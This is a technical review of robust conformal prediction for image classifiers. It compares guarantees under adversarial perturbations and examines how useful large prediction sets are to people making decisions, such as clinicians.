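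A simpler way to meet the same requirement is to alter each calibration image once, at random, and run ordinary conformal prediction on the altered images. If the test changes come from the same distribution, the counting argument guarantees 90% coverage without approximation. With unlimited data, the threshold is also no higher than aPRCP's, because it is the lowest one that reaches 90%. However, aPRCP limits how failures spread across images, because for most images the prediction set must contain the true label under most changes.

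Ghosh and colleagues tested aPRCP with random changes of length up to 0.125 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. They report that, with APS, RSCP's prediction sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet, and that aPRCP reduced each average by about 20 labels, with coverage close to 90%.

This comparison favours aPRCP. RSCP needs base models trained on noisy images, and these were not. Using models that were, Yan and colleagues measured 16.2 labels for RSCP on CIFAR-100 at the same radius. The aPRCP results also used 90% instead of 94.7% in step 2. The theorem then guarantees 90% coverage only if step 3 uses 100%, which would put every label in every set. Ghosh and colleagues must therefore have used a lower position in step 3, which guarantees less coverage than they measured.

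The main objection is that an attacker does not choose changes at random. If 1% of the changes to an image remove the true label from its set, the image counts as 99% covered, but an attacker who can find those changes succeeds every time.

Random changes are also much milder than attacks of the same length. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a random change of length 0.125 typically shifts each value by about half a colour step. If the score changed at a constant rate near the image, a random change would typically move it only about 1/55 (one over the square root of 3,072) as far as the worst change does. It would also lower the score as often as it raised it. Ordinary conformal prediction still missed its target under these random changes, so the networks must have been less smooth than this calculation assumes.

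Ghosh and colleagues also tested aPRCP against real attacks, using models trained on noisy images. Under the version of PGD for smoothed models, aPRCP's coverage stayed within about 2 percentage points of 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell below 80%. aPRCP's sets also had at least 10 fewer labels than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But on CIFAR-100, calibrating with random changes of length up to 1 instead of 0.125 made almost no difference. This suggests aPRCP's extra coverage came mostly from aiming above 90% in step 3, which doesn't require the random changes.

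A second theorem allows the test changes to come from a different distribution than the calibration changes. If the two distributions differ by at most d, raising the level in step 2 by d restores the guarantee. In the proof, d limits the difference between the densities at each point, but the argument works only if d limits the total probability that the distributions assign differently. In the example above, d can be at most 0.053, so the theorem covers a slightly wrong noise model. It doesn't cover an attacker who always picks the worst change, because that differs from a random draw by almost 1.

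### Auditing ordinary sets

Massena and colleagues keep the ordinary sets and prove a limit on how far an attack can lower their coverage. For each clean image, they define a restrictive set of the labels whose scores stay at or below the ordinary threshold under every change within the radius. If the true label is in the restrictive set, no attack within the radius can remove it from the ordinary set, so the probability that the restrictive set contains the true label is a lower bound on coverage under attack.

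The restrictive set is easy to compute for the Lipschitz networks in lip-rcp, where an attack of length ε lowers a logit by at most ε. If the cut-off is a logit of 0.20 and the true label's logit is 0.55, no ℓ2 attack shorter than 0.35 can remove the label. An audit measures this margin for many images, and the share of images with a margin of at least ε estimates the worst-case coverage at radius ε.

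Gendler and colleagues had already proposed a bound of this kind, the share of calibration scores at or below τ − M. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof. The true coverage under attack is a fixed number, but the supposed lower bound depends on which images are in the calibration set. If the true worst-case coverage is 80%, one calibration set might give 79% and another 81%, and 81% is too high to be a lower bound. The proof relies on a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance, but this level comes from the same data as the threshold. The paper that introduced CAS repeats the mistake. The error affects only the bounds for ordinary sets, so the guarantees for the robust sets in both papers still hold.

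The audit avoids the problem with a separate evaluation set of m labelled images held out from calibration. With the threshold fixed, the number of evaluation images that pass at a given radius follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact confidence bound. Massena and colleagues then divide the permitted error among up to m − 1 radii and use the fact that worst-case coverage cannot rise as the radius grows. The resulting bound holds for all radii at once and for any attack, so users don't have to choose a radius in advance. The appendix also subtracts 1/m, which the main theorem omits, but with 5,000 images this is only 0.02 percentage points.

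The confidence bound lowers the certified coverage by a few points. If 85% of 5,000 evaluation images pass at some radius, the certified coverage is about 82% at the 99.99% confidence that Massena and colleagues use. With 35,000 images, the number they used for ImageNet, the drop is a little over 1 point.

Massena and colleagues plot certified coverage as curves, without giving numbers for individual radii. On CIFAR-10, the curve for a Lipschitz network was higher than the one from a neural network verifier. The verifier ran on a different, smaller network, so the gap reflects differences in the models as well as in the bounds.

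When calibrated for 90% coverage on clean images with no allowance for attacks, RCP1 (the smoothing method that uses a single noisy copy) still guarantees coverage of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ε/σ) under attack. The table gives this minimum for σ = 0.25.

| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.0625 | 84.9% |
| 0.125 | 78.3% |
| 0.25 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% |

Leaving the sets unchanged is therefore reasonable at small radii, but at a radius of 0.5 the guarantee is too weak to be useful. An audit could give higher figures because it measures how the scores behave on real images.

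An audit limits how much coverage an attack can remove, but it does not keep the sets small under attack. An attacker can still add wrong labels to an ordinary set, up to all the labels in the clean image's robust set. The Lipschitz network may also have larger ordinary sets than an unconstrained one because it is less accurate.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies a similar average guarantee to single predictions. Its method, ProxC, either approves the model's top label or abstains. For any attack within the radius, calibration limits how often ProxC approves a label the attack has changed.

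On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, ProxC approved 56% of images using one pass through the network for each certificate. The usual smoothing certificate approved 70% but needed 1,950 passes. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so up to 9% of the approved labels could be ones an attack has changed. The guarantee also does not cover the model's ordinary errors.

### Calibrating at a chosen attack strength

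Certified methods do not yet reach an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Attacked calibration does, but the user must choose an attack strength. Qian and Xing's Theorem 1 estimates coverage when the real attack has a different strength, and their Theorem 2 uses that estimate to find the interval of strengths over which coverage stays within the tolerance β.

Both theorems approximate the network by a straight line near each image. Let c be the average rate at which an attack lowers the true label's probability on images near the cut-off, and let g be the density of these probabilities at the cut-off. Calibrating at strength ε_cal lowers the cut-off by about c × ε_cal, and a test attack lowers the true label's probability by about c × ε_test. Apart from statistical error, this gives

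coverage ≈ 90% − g × c × (ε_test − ε_cal).

Coverage stays within β of 90% when ε_test is within β/(g × c) of ε_cal, an interval of length 2β/(g × c). Qian and Xing's published interval is half as long because their proof of Theorem 1 counts part of the test attack twice. In both versions, changing ε_cal moves the interval without changing its length.

They tested this with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The table gives results for their ViTs trained at 4/255, which showed no sign of overfitting to the one-step FGSM attack on these datasets.

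| Dataset | Calibration attack | Test attacks with 88% to 92% coverage | Coverage at 10/255 | Average set size at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 6/255 to 11/255 | 89.4% | 4.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14/255 to 20/255 | 93.7% | 5.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 6/255 to 10/255 | 88.6% | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 14/255 to 18/255 | 94.2% | 30.8 |

In these results, a stronger calibration attack mainly shifts the interval, as Theorem 2 predicts, although Qian and Xing write that it widens the interval. On CIFAR-100, calibrating for too strong an attack makes the sets much larger. Under the same 10/255 attack, doubling the calibration strength added 5.6 points of coverage and increased the average set size by 78%.

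The ViT trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 did better still. Its coverage stayed between 89.9% and 91.7% at every test strength from 2/255 to 14/255, with about three labels per set. But its sets shrank as the attack strength rose from 2/255 to 8/255, which may be a mild form of overfitting to FGSM. Coverage might not hold over such a wide range of strengths under a better attack.

If the real attack is of the same kind but stronger than expected, coverage falls gradually. With calibration at 8/255 and a test attack of 14/255, coverage was 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% on CIFAR-100 for the ViTs in the table. A different kind of attack is more dangerous. Real networks curve within 8/255, so PGD can find worse changes than one step along the gradient, and the theorems then give no lower limit on coverage. If the network were linear near each image, that single step would be the worst attack, and the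 estimate would cover every other attack of the same strength. Because real networks are not linear, users should calibrate with the strongest attack available.

### Allowing for a share of corrupted inputs

Other guarantees cover shifts in the whole data distribution. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift with two numbers, a local radius ε and a global share ρ. The shift may move every example by up to ε and then replace a share ρ of the examples with anything. In an image classifier, ε could cover small changes to every photograph, and ρ could cover a few photographs from a broken camera.

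*When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the approach to safe planning, describes two effects on the threshold. The share ρ raises the quantile level from 90% to 90% + ρ because, in the worst case, the prediction sets miss the true labels of all the replaced examples, so the threshold must cover an additional share ρ of the original examples. The radius adds M, the largest score change that a local shift can cause, because the scores of the remaining examples rise by at most M.

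With ρ = 0, this is the usual method for building certified sets, so adding a global share makes the sets larger. In the earlier smoothing example with ε/σ = 0.5, the cut-off of 0.77 allowed up to four labels. If the threshold at the 95% level in that example is 0.75, a share of ρ = 5% raises the cut-off to 0.88, which allows up to eight labels. If ρ reaches 10%, the set must include every label.

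The sets can be much smaller if the user chooses a radius of zero and relies on the share alone, which makes them ordinary prediction sets with a higher coverage target. At a 99% target, 9% of the inputs can change in any way and overall coverage is still at least 90%. At this target, the HPS sets from Stutz and colleagues' normally trained networks averaged 2.93 labels on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on CIFAR-100.

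This guarantee holds for attacks of any size, but coverage on the corrupted inputs themselves may be zero, so it doesn't help someone who needs a reliable answer for an image that an attacker has altered. It suits a user who cares about the overall error rate and has good reason to think attacks are rare.

### The promises compared

The table compares these approaches with certified robust sets at a 90% target. The audit best suits someone who faces a capable attacker and wants to keep ordinary sets, because it assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses a change within the radius.

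| Approach | Promise | Assumption about the adversary | Size relative to certified robust sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness (aPRCP) | About 90% coverage, averaged over images and changes | Draws changes at random from a known distribution | Smaller; about 20 labels fewer than RSCP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| Audit of ordinary sets | A proved minimum coverage at every radius, usually below 90% | None beyond the radius | Smaller; the ordinary sets of the same network |
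| Calibration at a chosen strength | Coverage near 90% over a range of strengths | Uses the same kind of attack at a similar strength | No certified sets to compare at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| Global share ρ only | 90% coverage over all inputs, possibly none on corrupted ones | Alters at most a share ρ of inputs, by any amount | Usually smaller if ρ is well below 10%; ordinary sets at a target of 90% + ρ |
| Local radius and global share | 90% coverage over all inputs | Alters every input within the radius and a share ρ by any amount | Larger |

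## What a large robust set is worth to its user

A robust set that lists 90 of 100 labels can have a valid certificate and be almost useless to a doctor or a driver. Experiments with people suggest that small sets lead to better decisions. The argument for large sets is that they accurately reflect uncertainty, so the user knows to abstain, gather more data or ask a person. This argument holds only if full sets are not too common and the remaining small sets are reliable, and a 90% coverage guarantee does not ensure either condition.

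### How people perform with prediction sets

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) argues that improving one trust property of a model often harms another. Smaller sets are more useful at equal coverage, so Cresswell counts the larger sets on clean inputs that follow adversarial training as a drawback of robustness. An attack that adds wrong labels to a set does harm even if the true label stays in the set. Cresswell does not claim that nearly full sets are worthless, but the argument tends to support that conclusion.

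The main evidence is a pre-registered trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). The trial assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw RAPS sets with about the same coverage as the top three. The table compares the accuracy of the RAPS and top-three groups. The effect size is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across participants.

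| Task | Possible labels | Average RAPS set | Coverage | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

People were more accurate with the RAPS sets than with the top three labels in all three tasks. The RAPS sets were smaller on average and varied in size with difficulty, so the trial can't separate the two effects. A follow-up on the emotion task came closer to separating them by using the same model and coverage target with larger sets, which averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but each figure has a standard error of more than one point, so the difference is only suggestive.

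For sets of a given size, people did about equally well in both versions of the emotion task. Accuracy fell because fewer sets had a single label, which suggests that the share of single-label sets matters more than the average size. The model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, so people who saw the sets would have done better by always choosing it.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested larger sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. The 600 participants labelled ImageNet photographs after being shown no predictions, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a RAPS set. On ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with RAPS sets than with the top labels. On photographs degraded by blur, snow or frost, RAPS sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small.

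The results for degraded photographs are the best evidence here that fairly large sets can help people. The model's top labels were often wrong on these images, but the sets still had good coverage. However, blur and snow are not adversarial attacks, and even a set of 100 labels excludes 90% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

### Full sets as a reason to defer

Cresswell and colleagues found that people without help also did worse on examples that received larger sets. Users could therefore use set size to identify cases that need more attention. They add that adversarial images, by definition, do not fool people, so a human reviewer may be the strongest defence. If a full set leads a person to review an altered image, it can prevent a mistake.

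Users can identify hard images from set size only if set size depends on the input. The weighted coin's full sets don't help with this, because the coin ignores the image. Qian and Xing's adversarially trained ResNets had a milder form of the problem, since their sets stayed almost the same size as the attack grew stronger.

The small sets also have to be reliable. Suppose 60% of inputs get a full set, containing every label, and 40% get a set with one label, with 90% coverage overall. The full sets always contain the true label, so they contribute 60 of the 90 percentage points. The one-label sets need to contribute only the other 30, so they can be right as little as 75% of the time (30/40). A user who defers on the full sets and acts on the one-label sets could then be wrong in a quarter of the cases where they act.

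More generally, if a share s of inputs get a single label and the rest get full sets, the accuracy of the single labels can be as low as 1 − 0.1/s.

| Full sets | Single labels | Lowest accuracy of the single labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |

These figures are the worst that 90% coverage allows, and real sets can do much better. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage by set size on 25,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, with a 95% target. The 13,967 sets with at most one label had 96.1% coverage, close to the 97.4% for the 1,179 largest sets. Single labels were therefore reliable here, although the coverage guarantee did not ensure it.

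An attacker can make the single labels less reliable without lowering overall coverage. Suppose that of 100 inputs, 60 have full sets, 30 have a correct single label and 10 have a wrong one. If an attack turns 20 of the correct single labels into full sets, 10 correct and 10 wrong single labels remain. Coverage is still 90%, but the share of single labels that are correct falls from 75% to 50%.

The way a screen presents the sets can hide this problem. In the emotion task, the screen introduced a set with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns against applying average coverage to a single set in this way. In the 60/40 example, such a screen would show 90% beside single labels that are right 75% of the time.

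### Guarantees for the cases a user acts on

Conditional coverage, meaning coverage of at least 90% for every input, would solve the problem, because the single labels would then also be right at least 90% of the time. But guaranteeing it generally requires sets as large as the coin's.

A weaker version guarantees coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, by setting a separate threshold for each group. Cresswell notes that this makes the average set larger and leaves fewer calibration examples per group. The guarantee also doesn't directly apply to the inputs that get a single label, because the threshold determines which inputs those are.

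Another approach is to control errors only among the sets the user selects. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) lets the user define which sets are informative, such as those that are small enough or exclude a particular label. Its methods limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected sets that miss the true label. With a 10% limit, about 4 of 40 selected single-label sets could be wrong, instead of the 10 that ordinary coverage allows. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) derives the best selection rule for known label probabilities, then adjusts it so that the limit also holds with finite data.

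A stricter limit usually leaves fewer informative sets. Raising the overall coverage target has the same drawback. If 40% of inputs get a single label, a 98% target guarantees that at least 95% of those labels are right. But the higher target also enlarges some sets, and if the share of inputs with a single label falls to 25%, the guaranteed accuracy of those labels drops to 92%.

An adversarial version would have to account for how an attack changes both the selection and the coverage. ProxC doesn't do this, because its limit on changed labels applies to all inputs, not just the approved ones.

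### Choosing an action from a set

Users often need to choose an action, and some actions are safe for several labels. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, use this fact to make a case for prediction sets. They consider a user who wants a guaranteed level of utility, meaning how good the outcome is on some numerical scale. Write u(a, y) for the utility of action a when the true label is y, and ν for the guaranteed level. The requirement is

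P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1−α,

and the user wants ν to be as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can always take the form of a suitable prediction set followed by a max-min rule. The rule finds the lowest utility of each action over the labels in the set, then picks the action for which this lowest utility is highest.

The safety guarantee also holds for certified robust sets. Whenever the set contains the true label, the utility is at least the lowest value the rule uses. Robust coverage of 90% therefore ensures at least that utility with 90% probability under any attack within the radius.

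Kiyani and colleagues illustrate the rule with chest X-rays. They built the following table of utilities with the help of an AI system.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

With all four labels in the set, the rule chooses additional testing, which has a utility of at least 4. It also chooses testing for every set of two or three labels. The set {normal, pneumonia} guarantees a utility of only 4, the same as the full set, while {pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity} guarantees 7. The three-label set is more useful than the two-label set because it rules out "normal".

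In the 60/40 example, the rule would guarantee 4 for the full sets and 10 for the single labels, an average of 6.4. Testing everyone would guarantee 4 without looking at any X-rays. The sets thus seem to add 2.4, but a quarter of the single labels may be wrong, and a wrong "normal" leaves an ill patient untreated, with a utility of 0 or 1.

When the label is "normal", taking no action has a higher average utility than testing if the label is right more than 54% to 60% of the time, depending on which illness it might miss. An accuracy of 75% is high enough, but the 50% that the guarantee allows when 80% of the sets are full is not. A doctor who wants each kind of decision to be safe 90% of the time should not act on the label even at 75% accuracy.

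Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on archived X-rays against a baseline that chose the action with the highest expected utility according to calibrated probabilities. The baseline took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their method reduced this to under 10% at a 98% coverage target, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address the weakness shown in the 60/40 example. They require the coverage target to hold separately among the cases that lead to each action, so reliable decisions to test can't make up for unreliable decisions to do nothing. On the same X-ray data, with a 95% target, their method was the only one tested that met the target for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than the alternatives, but its guaranteed utility was slightly lower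 than that of Kiyani and colleagues' method.

Its sets averaged 3.37 of the four labels, compared with 3.25 for the earlier method and 3.8 for the weighted coin at 95% coverage. Kiyani and colleagues designed their sets to include every label for which the chosen action reaches its guaranteed utility, so a set can be large because one action suits many conditions. These results suggest that even a set listing most labels can support a decision, though neither group tested adversarial images.

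Hullman and colleagues doubt that people will use sets in this way. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so someone who wants the highest average utility has no single best way to use it, whereas calibrated probabilities would give them a clear rule. People may instead check their own guess against the set, consider only the options in it, or pick one of its labels at random. If the set contains all ten possible labels, every guess passes the check, no option is ruled out, and a random pick is right 10% of the time. The max-min rule still gives a clear answer, but that answer is useful only if some action is reasonably safe for every label.

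In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky. A set containing nine of ten possible conditions is still useful for this if it excludes the one that would make the treatment risky, but a set containing all ten rules out nothing.

Hullman and colleagues measure a signal's value by how much it would reduce the expected loss of an ideal user who otherwise knows only how common each label is. The value is zero if every image gets a full set, but full sets can be informative if only some images get them. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and full sets appear for 60% of ill patients but only 30% of healthy ones. A full set then raises the probability of illness from 20% to 33%. The user has to know these frequencies to benefit, and an attacker may be able to change them.

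*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users. An expert verifier finds the true label whenever it is in the set, so the expert's accuracy equals coverage, whatever the set size. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random. If every set contains all ten labels, the expert is always right and the guesser is right 10% of the time. The dispute over large sets is therefore partly about which kind of user to expect. However, the expert doesn't need a full set, because they can already find the right label among all ten.

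### Reporting usefulness

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, shows for two-label problems that methods with similar coverage can differ greatly in how often they commit to an answer, how often they defer, and how often a single label is wrong. Zwart proposes fixing the thresholds first and then measuring these rates on separate labelled data, which gives exact confidence bounds. For robust sets, a useful report would include:

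- the average size divided by the coin's average size at the same coverage
- the shares of single-label and full sets, and the accuracy of the single labels
- all of these figures for clean and attacked inputs, with the same threshold
- the cost of the cases that the user defers

Medical work already uses some of these measures. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian diagnosis with three possible labels, reports the share of full sets. It also uses log₂(3/set size) to measure how much a set narrows the options, which gives 1.58 bits for one label, 0.58 for two and 0 for three. The average in bits can differ even when the average set size is the same. If sets average two labels, it is 0.79 bits when half the sets are full and half have one label, but 0.58 when every set has two.

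This formula scores a wrong single label the same as a right one, so its result should be reported with the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) accounts for both set size and missed labels, and relates the reduction in set size to mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

Liu and colleagues' results for plain adversarial training show how the measures can conflict. A single-label APS set contains the model's top label, so either that label is right or the set misses the true label. The share of single-label sets therefore can't exceed top-1 accuracy plus the share of sets that miss the true label. For CIFAR-10 under PGD-100, the published figures give a limit of 50.2% + 9.4%, or about 60%, so at least 40% of images don't get a single-label set.

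| Dataset and images | Average set size | Size relative to the coin | Images without a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 1.62 | 17% | at least 8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | 3.10 | 34% | at least 40% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 6.19 | 7% | at least 24% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-100 | 23.8 | 26% | at least 62% |

Relative to the coin, the sets for attacked images look better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But someone who acts only on single labels would have to defer on at least 62% of attacked CIFAR-100 images, compared with at least 40% on CIFAR-10. The actual shares could be much higher. If the CIFAR-10 share were 40%, an attack on every image would give human reviewers about five times as much work as clean images do.

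Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how much reviews and mistakes cost. In the 60/40 example, using the sets on 100 inputs leads to 60 reviews and up to 10 mistakes, while reviewing everything takes 100 reviews. If reviewers are always right, the sets are sure to save money only if a mistake costs less than four reviews. If the single labels were right 96% of the time, they would produce 1.6 mistakes on average, and the sets would save money as long as a mistake cost less than 25 reviews.

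*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives simultaneous bounds on the risk among accepted outputs, the share of inputs accepted, and the utility after subtracting the penalty for deferral. If such bounds also held for every attack within a given radius, a user could tell before deployment whether a robust method was useful enough to justify its large sets.
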